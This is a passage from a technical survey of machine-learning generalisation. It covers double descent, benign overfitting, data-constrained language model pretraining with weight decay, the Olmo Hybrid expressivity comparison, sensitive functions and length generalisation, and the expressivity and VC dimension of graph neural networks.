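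The noise term has a similar origin. To fit the noise in one example without changing the output on the others, the weights must move along the part of that example's input that is perpendicular to all the other inputs. The squared length of this part is about p − n, so fitting noise of size e takes a step of squared length e²/(p − n). The noise in different examples is independent, so the squared length of the combined step is, on average, the sum of the individual squared lengths, which is s²n/(p − n) = s²/(g − 1).

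With r² = 5 and s² = 1, the formulas give:

| Features per example (g) | Missing signal | Fitted noise | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 9.00 | 9.00 |
| 1.1 | 0.45 | 10.00 | 10.45 |
| 1.5 | 1.67 | 2.00 | 3.67 |
| 2 | 2.50 | 1.00 | 3.50 |
| 5 | 4.00 | 0.25 | 4.25 |
| 10 | 4.50 | 0.11 | 4.61 |

Near the threshold, the model has barely enough parameters to fit the training data. Each input's feature vector is almost a linear combination of the others, so the model needs very large weights to fit the noise in that input's label. With more features, the model can fit the same noise with smaller weights, which add less error on new inputs.

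The error in the second descent may not fall below that of the best small model. In the table it falls only to about 3.5, while a model with half as many features as examples has an excess error of 1. After g ≈ 1.8 the missing signal grows faster than the noise term shrinks, and the error rises towards 5, which is what always predicting zero would give. If r² is no larger than s², the model does worse than predicting zero at every size above the threshold.

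The formulas keep r² the same for every p, so the task changes with model size, and it is more natural to read the table as one model trained on different amounts of data. A model with 1,000 features has an excess error of 3.5 with 500 examples, 10.45 with about 910 and 1 with 2,000, so nearly doubling the data can triple the error. *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks* (2026) shows double descent with the amount of data in a nonlinear network too, and finds that it depends on the label noise and the strength of the penalty.

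To compare sizes on a single task, suppose that 1,000 features contribute equally to the answer but the model sees only p of them. The hidden features then act as extra noise. With 500 examples and the same total signal and noise as before, the excess error is:

| Features the model sees | 0 | 250 | 550 | 750 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excess error | 5 | 8.5 | 35 | 7 | 3.5 |

The largest model is now the best, because each added feature also reveals some of the hidden signal. Hastie and colleagues found that when a model leaves out enough of the signal, its lowest error can lie past the threshold, although in their version the error eventually rises again. They also studied the case where every feature is a noisy measurement of the same few underlying quantities. Each new feature then adds information about those quantities, and in natural settings the error keeps falling however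 many features one adds.

A penalty on the squared weights removes much of the problem. In the equal-variance model, Hastie and colleagues showed that the best penalty gives a lower error than the smallest exact fit at every g. When the features are noisy measurements of a few quantities, however, the best penalty goes to zero as the number of features becomes very large, so fitting the noise exactly does not raise the error.

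### When fitting noise does little harm

Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, studied when overfitting is benign, meaning that the smallest-norm exact fit to noisy data predicts almost as well as the best linear rule. This can't happen when all features have the same variance and matter equally. In that case, the noise does little harm only if there are far more features than data points, and the fit then misses most of the signal. Benign overfitting can happen when the variances are unequal.

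For example, suppose there are 1,000 training examples and ten features with variance 1 that carry the whole signal. Another 100,000 features are irrelevant and have variance 0.0001 each. On these low-variance features, each training input has its own random pattern, and the patterns of different inputs are almost perpendicular. The model can therefore fit the noise in each example by putting a little weight on that example's pattern. A new input overlaps with these patterns only by chance, which adds an error of about s² × 1,000/100,000, or 1% of the noise variance s². Estimating the ten important weights adds about another 1%, as it would in ordinary regression.

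The faint features also act like a penalty on the important weights, because the learner can use the faint features to fit part of every answer. The strength of this penalty is the faint features' total variance, which is 10. With 1,000 examples, it shrinks the important weights by only about 1%.

Bartlett and colleagues' theorem covers any set of variances. Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the variances of the data along perpendicular directions, a list that mathematicians call the spectrum. After setting aside the first k directions, the effective number of the others is

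R_k = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ², summing over i > k

This equals N if N directions remain with equal variance, and is smaller if a few of them dominate. Let k* be the smallest k for which the remaining variances add up to at least bn times the largest of them, where b is a constant. The cost of fitting the noise is then, up to constant factors,

s² (k*/n + n/R_k*)

In the example, k* is 10 and R_k* is 100,000, so each of the two error terms is 1%. If k* is comparable to n or larger, the excess error is at least a fixed fraction of the noise variance. The model also retains the signal only if the total variance is small compared with n times λ₁.

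To meet these requirements, the variances must fall slowly enough to leave many faint directions but fast enough to keep the total small. If the i-th variance is 1/i², the variances after the k-th add up to about 1/k, which is only k times the next one, so k* is of order n and overfitting is not benign. With infinitely many directions and a fixed spectrum, Bartlett and colleagues found that variances of the form 1/(i^α · ln^β(i + 1)) allow benign overfitting only if α = 1 and β > 1.

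With finitely many directions, the conditions are much less delicate. In one example, each variance is the sum of a term that falls off exponentially across directions and a small constant that is the same for all of them. Overfitting is then benign if the number of directions grows faster than the number of examples, n, and the constants sum to a total that is small compared with n but not exponentially small. Bartlett and colleagues regard this as the more typical case. They caution that their theorem doesn't apply directly to deep networks. Even very wide networks that behave almost like linear models violate its assumption that the data have independent components.

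Simon, Karkada and colleagues (2023), in *More Is Better in Modern Machine Learning*, object that this analysis gives noise too much weight. If the noise stays fixed while the data grow, almost all the remaining error eventually comes from noise, and it is best to fit as little of it as possible. Fitting the data exactly can then at best be harmless, yet practitioners often find that it helps. The paper also cites experiments in which fitting deliberately noisy labels caused a lasting increase in neural networks' test error.

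They therefore kept the noise comparable to the part of the signal that the learner has not yet captured. In kernel regression, suppose that the i-th variance falls as i^(−α) and the squared size of the target's i-th component falls as i^(−β). With large samples, the best penalty is zero exactly when the noise, relative to the error that would remain without noise or penalty, is at most

(β − α) / (α(α − 1))

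A larger β means that more of the target lies in directions of high variance, which the model learns first. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and photographed house numbers, the kernel method had its lowest test error when its training error was almost zero. After noise was added to the labels, a positive penalty worked best, as the formula predicts. Whether exact fitting is a good idea therefore depends on the target and the amount of noise as well as the spectrum.

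### More random features never hurt if the penalty is right

Simon and colleagues' main theorem concerns random-feature regression, which uses a network with one hidden layer of p units whose incoming weights are random and stay fixed. Training adjusts only the output weights, with a penalty on their squares. Adding a unit enlarges the hypothesis class, since setting the new unit's output weight to zero gives back the smaller network.

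According to the theorem, adding features or training examples never raises the expected test error if each model uses its best penalty. The error strictly falls if the target contains anything the features can learn. In 2021 Nakkiran and colleagues had proved a special case, in which all directions of the input are alike, and conjectured the general result.

The proof starts from a formula for the test error. One can split the target into components, where vᵢ is the size of the i-th component and λᵢ measures how strongly the random features represent it. The learner on average misses a fraction

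uᵢ = γ/(λᵢ + γ)

of each component. The number γ acts as a threshold, so the learner captures components with λᵢ far above γ and misses those far below it. A stronger penalty raises γ, while more examples or features generally lower it. After some rearrangement, the formula for the test error, including the noise in the new answers, is

[ Σ (uᵢ² + uᵢ(1 − uᵢ) · D/(p − q)) vᵢ² + s² ] / [ 1 − (q + D²/(p − q))/n ]

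where q = Σ (1 − uᵢ)² and D = Σ uᵢ(1 − uᵢ).

If we add features to a model with its best penalty, and strengthen the penalty just enough to keep γ the same, then the uᵢ, q and D also stay the same. The number of features appears only in the two fractions with denominator p − q, and both get smaller. The numerator of the formula falls and its denominator rises, so the error goes down. With this penalty, the larger model beats the smaller model's best result, and with its own best penalty it does at least as well. The same argument works for adding examples, except that only the n in the formula's denominator changes.

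The theorem has several conditions:

- Someone has to choose the penalty well. With a fixed, weak penalty the error can still peak near the threshold.
- The result is about squared error averaged over random draws of the data and features, so a particular added feature can do harm.
- The formula itself is an approximation. Simon and colleagues prove the theorem rigorously for the formula, but call their derivation of the formula nonrigorous. It treats the components as independent Gaussian numbers, and they expect it to become exact as the numbers of examples, features and components grow together. It already matched experiments on CIFAR-10 with only 256 training images.
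- Networks that learn their features during training are outside its scope.

Simon and colleagues also proved that without any penalty, once there are more features than examples, adding more features only lowers the error. Hastie and colleagues' formula, in which the error can rise again at large g, doesn't contradict this, because the task in their formula changes with p. Simon and colleagues add features to a fixed task, as in the example with 1,000 equally important features.

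They explain the benefit of size by describing a finite set of random features as a noisy approximation to an ideal model with infinitely many. Adding features brings the model closer to this ideal. The ideal model is extremely expressive, but a suitable penalty keeps it from fitting arbitrary patterns.

### Counting the parameters a model effectively uses

Curth and colleagues argue that, outside deep learning, double descent is compatible with the old U-shaped curve because the horizontal axis of the published plots combines two different ways of adding parameters.

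This is easiest to see in the experiment with decision trees. A tree sorts inputs into groups, called leaves, and predicts the average training answer in each. A single tree can't have more leaves than there are training examples, so Belkin and colleagues added leaves to one tree until it reached its maximum size, then averaged the predictions of more and more full-sized trees. Test error peaked where they switched from adding leaves to adding trees. When leaves are added while the number of trees stays fixed, test error falls and then either rises or levels off. Adding trees of a fixed size only lowers it. Curth and colleagues could move the peak or remove it by switching earlier.

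They found the same in an experiment with boosting, a method that adds small trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. Belkin and colleagues had added trees until the training error was almost zero, then averaged several models built this way.

Curth and colleagues proved that, in linear regression, the exact fit with the smallest weights gives the same predictions as a two-step method. The first step uses only the inputs to find n perpendicular directions that span them. The second step fits one weight to each direction. Adding features therefore increases the number of fitted weights only up to the threshold. Past it, extra features change the directions, but the number of fitted weights stays at n.

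Curth and colleagues varied the number of directions and the number of features separately. Test error fell and then rose as they used more directions, but it fell steadily when they added features and kept the number of directions fixed. Alternating between the two kinds of increase produced curves with several peaks. They also found a second descent in models that never fit their training data exactly, so the peak does not require interpolation.

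To put all models on one scale, they used the fact that each of these methods predicts a weighted sum of the training answers, Σ aᵢ(x)yᵢ. They define the effective number of parameters as

n × (average of Σ aᵢ(x)² over a set of inputs x)

A method that averages the k nearest neighbours gives each a weight of 1/k, so with n training examples it has n/k effective parameters. Ordinary least squares with p features has p effective parameters on the training inputs. Once a regression model fits the data exactly, its prediction at each training input is that input's own answer, so the effective number there stays at n however large the model gets. On new inputs, the number can fall as the model grows. In the equal-variance model it is n/(g − 1), where g is the ratio of features to examples, so with 500 examples, 550 features give 5,000 effective parameters, 1,000 features give 500, and 5,500 features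 give 50. When Curth and colleagues plotted test error against the effective number on new inputs, the curves for trees, boosting and regression all became U-shaped again.

The difference between training inputs and new inputs may also explain why statisticians overlooked the second descent for so long. Much of the early theory measured error on the training inputs with freshly drawn noise. By that measure, a model that fits the training answers exactly always has an excess error of s², so making it larger can't reduce the error.

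The argument removes one part of the paradox, because the predictions of large models that predict well vary less than those of models near the threshold. But the return of the U is weaker evidence than it looks. When the weights aᵢ don't depend on the answers, the variance due to noise is s² times the effective number divided by n, so the plot comes close to showing the error against one of its own parts. The effective number also can't be determined from the hypothesis class alone, since it depends on which exact fit the learner chooses and on the inputs it meets. The class and its VC dimension keep growing with every added feature, so the classical expectation that a more expressive class means worse predictions still fails in these experiments. Curth and colleagues leave open whether their account extends to deep networks.

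### Learning a rule and memorising its exceptions

In the cases discussed so far, memorising irregular labels has been at best harmless, but some irregularities are worth remembering. Someone learning English needs both the rule that turns "jump" into "jumped" and the fact that "go" becomes "went". *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) analyses when a model can learn both.

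The inputs are Gaussian vectors with d coordinates. With probability 1 − ε, a training label follows a rule, the sign of w·x for some hidden vector w. Otherwise the label is +1 or −1 with equal probability and represents an isolated fact. The learner isn't told which labels follow the rule, so the facts look like noise to it. They differ from noise in the scoring, which counts both how often the learner applies the rule correctly to new inputs and how many of the facts it recalls.

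A linear classifier can't do well at both learning the rule and storing the facts. If its weights match the rule, it gets about half of the facts wrong, and if its weights are adjusted to fit the facts, it gets worse at the rule. More expressive models can do well at both. Farné and colleagues studied kernel regression, the limit of random-feature regression with infinitely many features. For large d, only two properties of the kernel matter: the strength of its linear part, μ₁², which lets the model learn the rule, and the combined strength of its nonlinear parts, μ⋆², which lets it store facts. As the penalty goes to zero, any kernel with a nonlinear part recalls every fact.

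With squared error as the loss, the penalty that is best for learning the rule is

μ₁² (π/(2(1 − ε)²) − 1) − μ⋆²

or zero if this is negative. The nonlinear part thus works as a built-in penalty on the linear part, much as the faint features did in benign overfitting. If it is too weak, the learner needs an additional penalty to learn the rule well, and then forgets some facts. If it is too strong, the learner recalls all the facts but learns the rule less well.

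When a tenth of the labels are facts, a kernel with μ⋆² = 0.94μ₁² can recall every fact and still learn the rule as well as any kernel and penalty can with this loss. With about 2.2 examples per input coordinate, it misapplies the rule to 20.8% of new inputs. The best possible learner, which need not recall any facts, has an error of 20.1%. The kernel that corresponds to random ReLU units has a ratio μ⋆²/μ₁² of only about 0.36, so it cannot recall every fact when it learns the rule as well as possible.

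Spare capacity is necessary for this result. With finitely many random features, Farné and colleagues found that perfect recall is possible only if there are enough of them, and that adding features let the model reach better combinations of rule learning and recall. When data are plentiful, however, the error on the rule falls only as 1/√n for these kernels with squared error, compared with 1/n for the best possible learner, so halving the error takes four times as much data instead of twice as much.

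Farné and colleagues also tested networks that learn their own features. The rule was to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10. The facts were random labels on pictures of cars, which made up 1,228 of the 6,144 training images. After training each network, they froze everything except its output weights and refitted those with different penalties. With random, untrained features, the penalty that gave the best test accuracy on cats and dogs made the model get a substantial fraction of the facts wrong. The features of a trained two-layer network improved both test accuracy and recall of the facts. With the features of a four-layer network, the fit with the best test accuracy still reproduced every fact.

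This suggests that learned features can largely remove the conflict, although Farné and colleagues don't claim that depth itself is the cause. The test was also easier than the theoretical model in one respect, because all the exceptions were cars, which a network can learn to tell apart from cats and dogs. In the theoretical model, nothing about an input marks it as an exception.

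## Larger and more expressive language models

Language models have kept improving as developers made them larger, but their ordinary training hardly tests whether size leads to overfitting. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, a model learns to predict the next token in a very large collection of text. It usually goes through the text only once, so it predicts each passage before training on it. Unless the text contains many duplicates, the training loss is therefore close to the loss on new text.

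Language models are usually trained on more tokens than they have parameters. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, note that developers of small models now use up to 2,000 tokens per parameter instead of the usual 20. By contrast, the image networks that Zhang and colleagues trained on random labels had 24 to 35 weights per training image.

This situation may not last. Kim and colleagues estimate that web text grows by about 3% a year, while the computing power used for pretraining grows fourfold. According to *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026), repeated data is already becoming harder to avoid. Some researchers have therefore begun to train large models on small, fixed collections of text, which tests overfitting much more directly.

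### Training on a fixed supply of text

Kim and colleagues limited their training data to 200 million tokens of web text but set no limit on compute. They trained models with 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters, so the largest had seven parameters per token. At first they used the usual weight decay of 0.1 and tuned the learning rate and number of passes over the data for each model size.

The models overfitted. For the 300-million-parameter model, extra passes over the text first lowered the loss on held-out text and then raised it, while the training loss kept falling. Adding parameters eventually raised the held-out loss too, which was higher for the 1.4-billion-parameter model than for the one with 600 million. When every model made four passes, the training loss fell with model size but the held-out loss still rose. The largest model was unusually wide and had only 16 layers, compared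 with 24 in the next largest, which may explain part of its poor result.

Kim and colleagues then tuned the weight decay as well. In their training method, each step shrinks every weight by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the weight decay. At a learning rate of 0.001, the customary setting removes 0.01% of a weight per step. The best settings were 0.8 for the smallest model, 1.6 for the next and 3.2 for the two largest, which removes 0.32% per step and is about 30 times the usual value. With these settings the loss fell at every increase in size, closely following

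L(N) = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

where N is the number of parameters in billions. Doubling the size roughly halves the excess over 3.43, which is about 0.35 for the smallest model and 0.04 for the largest. The formula has three constants and Kim and colleagues fitted it to only four models, but the estimated limit moved by at most 0.02 between random seeds.

The best weight decay penalty depended on model size. When Kim and colleagues gave every model the weight decay that suited the smallest one, the loss no longer fell steadily as the models grew. This agrees with Simon and colleagues' theorem for random-feature models, which also requires the best penalty at each size.

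Even an infinitely large model would not get everything possible out of the data. Kim and colleagues also trained several models independently and averaged their outputs. They estimated the best loss that each approach could reach with 200 million tokens:

| Approach | Best loss |
|---|---|
| One model, customary weight decay | 3.75 |
| One model of unlimited size, tuned weight decay | 3.43 |
| Average of unlimited models with 300 million parameters each | 3.27 |
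| Average of unlimited models of unlimited size | 3.17 |

Lowering the loss from 3.75 to 3.17 is like choosing among 24 equally likely tokens instead of 43. The last three rows are extrapolations, but an average of three 300-million-parameter models already had a loss below 3.43.

A further experiment separates expressivity from training. Kim and colleagues generated text with eight models of 300 million parameters, then trained a new model of the same size on a mixture of this text and the original tokens. The new model had a loss of 3.36, compared with 3.57 for the best model of that size trained directly on the original tokens. All the human-written text came from the same 200 million tokens in both cases. Because the two models have the same architecture, the better function was in the hypothesis class of both, but direct training did not find it.

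### How scarce data affects models of different sizes

*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) confirmed the main result with five model sizes and four amounts of text, from 100 to 400 million tokens. The models grew in depth and width together, so an unusual ratio of depth to width can't explain the result. With 100 million tokens and tuned weight decay, the loss fell with each increase in model size, from 3.62 at 72 million parameters to 3.34 at 1.4 billion.

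The need for strong weight decay decreased as the data grew. For the largest model, the best value was 3.2 with 100 million tokens but 0.8 with 400 million. For the smallest, the usual 0.1 was best once there were 300 million tokens. A weight decay 30 times the usual value therefore helps when a model has many parameters per token, but we shouldn't expect it to suit ordinary pretraining. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) supports this. Raising the weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 reduced a fitted measure of overfitting by about 70%, but it increased the loss at every compute budget when the models made only one pass over the data.

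Xu and colleagues also corrected the formula that researchers usually fit to such results. The Chinchilla law, named after a 2022 language model, is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where D is the number of training tokens and the other letters are fitted constants. Because it adds separate terms for size and data, it implies that a given shortage of data costs every model the same amount. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, larger models lost more. Their replacement combines the two terms before taking a power. With N and the number of distinct tokens U both in billions, it is

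L = 0.306 + (39.3/N^0.796 + 92.4/U^0.697)^0.179

According to this formula, cutting the data from 400 to 100 million tokens raises the loss by 0.26 for the smallest model and by 0.44 for the largest. The largest model still has the lower loss at both amounts. The formula's typical error was 0.008, compared with 0.027 for the Chinchilla law, and it also fitted Kim and colleagues' results much better.

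Poorly chosen regularisation can also distort comparisons between kinds of model. Earlier work had found that masked diffusion models, which learn to fill in randomly hidden tokens, cope better with repeated text than ordinary language models do. Xu and colleagues reproduced this at 257 million parameters with the usual weight decay, where the diffusion model's loss was 3.60 and the ordinary model's was 3.88. With strong weight decay the losses were 3.48 and 3.42 respectively, so most of the apparent advantage had come from regularising the ordinary model too weakly. The diffusion losses are only upper limits on the true values.

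Hiding tokens did help a little when added to strong weight decay. Xu and colleagues trained ordinary models to predict the next token from both intact and partly hidden text. The gain grew from 0.006 in the smallest model to about 0.03 in the largest, and they estimate that the method helps about as much as having 1.3 times as much distinct text. Smaller batches may work in a similar way. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) reports that smaller batches than usual work better when text is repeated, probably because the noisier training steps act as regularisation.

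All these experiments are small by the standards of commercial models. They show that a language model can overfit because it has too many parameters for its data, and that a suitable penalty can remove the problem at the sizes tested.

### Architectures that can represent more

Adding parameters or changing the architecture can enlarge a hypothesis class. Most language models are transformers, which rely on attention. At each position, an attention layer compares the current token with earlier ones and takes a weighted average of information from them. A recurrent layer instead processes the text in order, updating a fixed-size summary, called its state, at every token.

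Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, compared what these layers can represent on their own and together. They consider three problems:

- In recall, the model has to look up one entry in a long list, such as the 36th bit. Attention can do this at any length. A recurrent layer can't, because its state is too small to store an arbitrarily long list.
- In state tracking, the model has to follow a series of changes, such as swaps among five cups in a shell game. Suitable recurrent layers can do this. A transformer with a fixed number of layers can't do it for sequences of every length, assuming a widely believed but unproved conjecture about circuits (TC⁰ ≠ NC¹).
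- In state-based recall, the model has to follow swaps among five variables and then use one of them to look up an entry in a list. This occurs when one works out by hand what a computer program will do. Neither kind of layer is sufficient, again assuming the conjecture in the case of attention, but a model with both can track the variables first and then look up the entry.

To track swaps, the recurrent layers need a matrix with a negative eigenvalue. Olmo Hybrid uses Gated DeltaNet layers, which at each token multiply their state by a matrix close to I − 2kkᵀ, where I is the identity matrix and k is a vector of length 1 that depends on the token. If k is (1, −1)/√2, this matrix swaps a pair of numbers, turning (p, q) into (q, p). The original version of the layer lacks the factor of 2, so its matrix has no negative eigenvalue and would instead replace both numbers with their average, erasing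 the difference between them.

Small trained models behaved as the theory predicts. On state-based recall, the hybrid stayed almost perfect at every length tested, while the transformer and the purely recurrent model became less accurate as the problems got longer. Without negative eigenvalues, the hybrid's accuracy dropped to 57% with 128 swaps, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

### The 7-billion-parameter comparison

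Merrill and colleagues then trained a full-sized hybrid to compare with Olmo 3, an existing transformer from the same institute. Three quarters of Olmo 3's attention layers look back over only a limited stretch of text, and the hybrid has Gated DeltaNet layers in their place. Both models trained on about 6 trillion tokens. They were closely but not exactly matched, since the hybrid had 7.0 billion parameters to the transformer's 6.8 billion and used an improved mixture of training data and a different learning-rate schedule.

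The hybrid reached the same loss on web text with 35% fewer tokens. It reached the same accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, with 49% fewer. It was also much better at finding information in long inputs, scoring 76.9 against 70.9 at a length of about 64,000 tokens when both models used the same method of extending their range. But it did worse on several benchmarks:

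| Stage of training | Benchmark | Olmo 3 | Olmo Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | Code | 19.6 | 17.1 |
| After pretraining | General question answering | 68.5 | 66.8 |
| After pretraining | LBPP (programming) | 6.3 | 2.9 |
| After pretraining | DeepMind Math | 15.7 | 13.2 |
| After preference training | BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 69.3 | 57.3 |
| After preference training | AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 23.5 | 10.1 |
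| After preference training | AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 20.4 | 10.2 |

The deficits after pretraining mostly disappeared by the end of the next stage, which used more carefully selected data. Preference training is a late stage that teaches the model which of two answers people prefer. The deficits after this stage are harder to interpret, because Merrill and colleagues reused a procedure designed for Olmo 3 and their results were sensitive to numerical settings in the software that runs the model. The hybrid kept its lead on MMLU throughout.

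A set of smaller models gives a cleaner comparison because Merrill and colleagues trained them all on the same data with the same settings. They fitted the Chinchilla law to these transformers and hybrids, which had up to about a billion parameters. When they fixed both exponents at 0.22, the data coefficient B was 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer, and the other constants showed no clear difference. If those other constants are equal, the hybrid needs about 43% fewer tokens to reach the same loss. But when they left the exponents free, the uncertainty was too large to establish a difference in any single coefficient.

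These savings reflect how quickly a model learns from fresh text. The comparison shows that an architecture that can represent more kinds of computation need not predict new text any worse. Because single-pass training leaves hardly any gap between training and test loss, it is not evidence that the hybrid is less prone to overfitting.

### Why expressivity might improve scaling

Merrill and colleagues offer an explanation for why the ability to follow swaps should help a model answer questions about history or medicine, based on an earlier theory by Eric Michaud and colleagues. In this theory, predicting text consists of many separate tasks, each of which a model either has or hasn't learned. The k-th most common task accounts for a share of tokens proportional to 1/k^(α+1), and a model learns it after training on T relevant tokens.

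After D tokens, the model has learned the tasks up to a rank proportional to (D/T)^(1/(α+1)). The rarer tasks it has not yet learned make up a share of tokens proportional to (T/D)ᵇ, where b = α/(α+1). The average loss therefore falls smoothly as a power of D, even though the model learns each task all at once.

To bring in expressivity, Merrill and colleagues add three assumptions. First, an architecture is unable to express each task with the same probability ε, however common the task is. Second, learning a task lowers the loss by Δ if the architecture can express it and by Δ′ if it can't, where Δ′ is no larger than Δ. Third, a task that the architecture can't express needs at least as many parameters and relevant tokens, T′ instead of T, because the model has to approximate it with something like a large lookup table. The excess loss after D tokens is then proportional to

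[(1 − ε) Δ Tᵇ + ε Δ′ T′ᵇ] / Dᵇ

and a more expressive architecture, with a smaller ε, has a lower loss at every D. The exponent b stays the same, as it roughly did in the experiments. The theory also explains how unrelated abilities could benefit. A model that spends fewer parameters on one task has more left for others.

The conclusion follows easily from the assumptions, so the explanation is only as good as they are. Suppose that the hybrid can express every task, that Δ′ equals Δ, and that b is 0.22. The measured ratio of 94.9 to 83.7 would then imply that a transformer that can't express a tenth of the tasks needs nearly 50 times as many examples of each of those tasks, and that one that can't express a hundredth needs about 180,000 times as many. The theory is therefore plausible only if tasks the transformer can't express are fairly common in ordinary text, and Merrill and colleagues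 don't measure how common they are. The proofs about state tracking also concern inputs of unlimited length, whereas a deep transformer can follow a short series of swaps.

Under the lookup-table argument, a table should need extra parameters as well as extra data, but the fits showed no clear difference in how efficiently the two architectures use parameters. Merrill and colleagues conclude that the version of their theory that requires extra data but no extra parameters currently fits the results best.

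Merrill and colleagues' own experiments contain stronger evidence against the explanation. Without negative eigenvalues, the hybrid can't perform swaps and no longer succeeds at state-based recall, but removing them barely affected how well the models predicted text. In the billion-parameter hybrids, the average on a set of standard tasks was 0.669 bits per byte with negative eigenvalues and 0.667 without, where lower is better. In the explanation's favour, hybrids with Mamba2, a recurrent layer that can't track such states, did worse than those with Gated DeltaNet. Merrill and colleagues suggest that Gated DeltaNet may have some other advantage, and note that the large hybrid also trained more stably than Olmo 3. They call their theory a plausible explanation and warn against taking its exact predictions seriously. The evidence that the hybrid learns faster is considerably better than the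 evidence that expressivity is the reason.

### Functions a transformer can represent but rarely learns

The third assumption also implies that a function is easy to learn whenever the architecture can express it compactly. Parity, which is 1 if an odd number of input bits are 1, is a counterexample. In 2022 David Chiang and Peter Cholak wrote down the weights of a small transformer that computes parity for inputs of any length. Training rarely finds such weights when the inputs are long, even though the output depends on every bit, so there is no hidden subset to discover.

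Michael Hahn and Mark Rofin explained this in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024). A function's sensitivity at an input is the number of bits that would each change the answer if flipped alone. For 1,000 random bits, the average sensitivity is 1 for the function that returns the first bit. It is about 25 for majority, because most votes are not close enough for one flip to change the result. For parity it is 1,000, since every flip changes the answer.

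Such functions are awkward to compute with attention because attention takes averages. Suppose a layer averages 1,000 bits. Inputs with 500 and 501 ones must produce opposite answers, but their averages are 0.500 and 0.501. Later layers can magnify this difference with large weights or normalisation, but they magnify errors equally. A change in the weights that shifts the average by 0.001 is therefore enough to reverse the answer, and this margin shrinks as the input gets longer.

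Hahn and Rofin proved a general version of this. Transformers that compute highly sensitive functions of long inputs sit at isolated points in weight space, where small random changes to the weights ruin the result. Such functions therefore occupy very little of weight space, much like the complex functions in Mingard and colleagues' experiments, and training tends towards less sensitive functions that fit the same data. The theorem describes where the solutions lie but doesn't follow training step by step, so it suggests that gradient descent is likely to miss them without proving that it must.

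The explanation also accounts for a known remedy, which is to train the transformer to write down the running parity after each bit. Each step then depends on only two bits, the previous result and the next input, so its sensitivity is at most 2 and training becomes much easier.

### Inputs longer than those in training

A model may also learn a function correctly at the lengths it trained on but fail on longer inputs. The usual generalisation guarantees don't apply to longer inputs, because they come from a different distribution than the training data. The model's behaviour on them depends on its inductive bias.

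In *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024), Xinting Huang and colleagues proposed a way to predict which functions transformers will generalise to longer inputs. They analysed an idealised learner that considers only transformers that fit all inputs up to some length, and prefers those with small weights and simple use of positions. They proved that, once that length is large enough, this learner gets all longer inputs right if a short program can compute the function by counting positions and comparing the counts. This condition holds for majority but not for parity.

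They then trained ordinary transformers on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. The theory predicted the results well. For example, the transformers could copy longer strings if no token occurred twice, but not if tokens repeated. When no token repeats, the model can find the token it has just written in the original string and copy the one after it. When tokens repeat, it may find the wrong occurrence and copy the wrong next token. A transformer can represent both tasks at the training lengths, but only copying without repeats has a simple solution that works at every length.

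Parity can be easy for a different kind of learner. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025), by Thomas Chen, Tengyu Ma and Zhiyuan Li, studies learners that choose the simplest hypothesis that fits, including the case of finite automata, which are machines that move between a fixed number of states as they read an input. If the correct automaton has n states, a learner that picks the smallest automaton consistent with all inputs of length up to 2n − 2 gets every longer input right. Parity needs two states, one for even and one for odd, so the answers for inputs of at most two bits determine it. A recurrent layer with negative eigenvalues can imitate this automaton by swapping two numbers whenever it reads a 1, using nearly the same weights at every length.

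## When extra expressivity makes generalisation worse

Extra expressivity can still make generalisation worse. Graph neural networks are the clearest case, because we can rank them by which graphs they can tell apart. Diffusion models that generate images are another, since one that minimised its training loss exactly would only produce copies of its training images.

### Which graphs a network can tell apart

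A graph consists of vertices and edges that join some of them, like the atoms and bonds of a molecule. Most graph neural networks use message passing. Each vertex v starts with a list of numbers h(v), such as a code for the type of atom, and each layer replaces this list with

f( h(v), Σ g(h(u)) )

where the sum runs over the neighbours u of v, and f and g are small networks with trainable weights. After the last layer, the network adds up the lists of all the vertices and computes its answer from the total.

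The Weisfeiler–Leman test, published in 1968, is a quick way to check whether two graphs differ in structure. All vertices start with the same colour, or with a colour that depends on their type. In every round, two vertices of the same colour get different colours if they have different numbers of neighbours of some colour. The test stops when a round separates no further vertices. If the two graphs then have different numbers of vertices of some colour, their structures differ.

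One round distinguishes a chain of four vertices from a star with three arms, because only the star has a vertex with three neighbours. But the test can't distinguish a ring of six vertices from two separate triangles. Every vertex in both graphs has two neighbours, so all the vertices have the same colour in every round.

A message-passing network fails on this pair for the same reason. All twelve vertices start with the same list and receive the same sum in every layer, so the two totals are equal whatever the weights are. *WL meet VC* (Morris, Geerts and colleagues, 2023) builds on two proofs from 2019 that message passing can't separate any graphs that the test can't tell apart.

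One way to make the networks more expressive is to label each vertex with the number of triangles it belongs to, which is zero in the ring and one in the triangles. Another is to keep a list for every pair or larger group of vertices instead of for each individual vertex.

### Bounds that grow with the number of distinguishable graphs

For graph networks, the ability to tell inputs apart determines the VC dimension. Morris and colleagues proved that, on graphs of limited size with yes-or-no features at the vertices, the VC dimension of networks with L layers and unlimited width equals the number of graphs that L rounds of the Weisfeiler-Leman test can tell apart. The VC dimension can't exceed this number because a network gives the same label to any two graphs that the test can't tell apart. It reaches this number because a wide enough network can imitate the test on all these graphs and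 then attach any label to each outcome.

For example, there are 52 structurally different graphs with one to five vertices, and the test distinguishes all of them. The VC dimension on these graphs is therefore 52 for networks with enough layers. If the graphs can be any size, the VC dimension is infinite. According to *A note on the VC dimension of 1-dimensional GNNs* (2024), this is true even for a network with one layer and one parameter.

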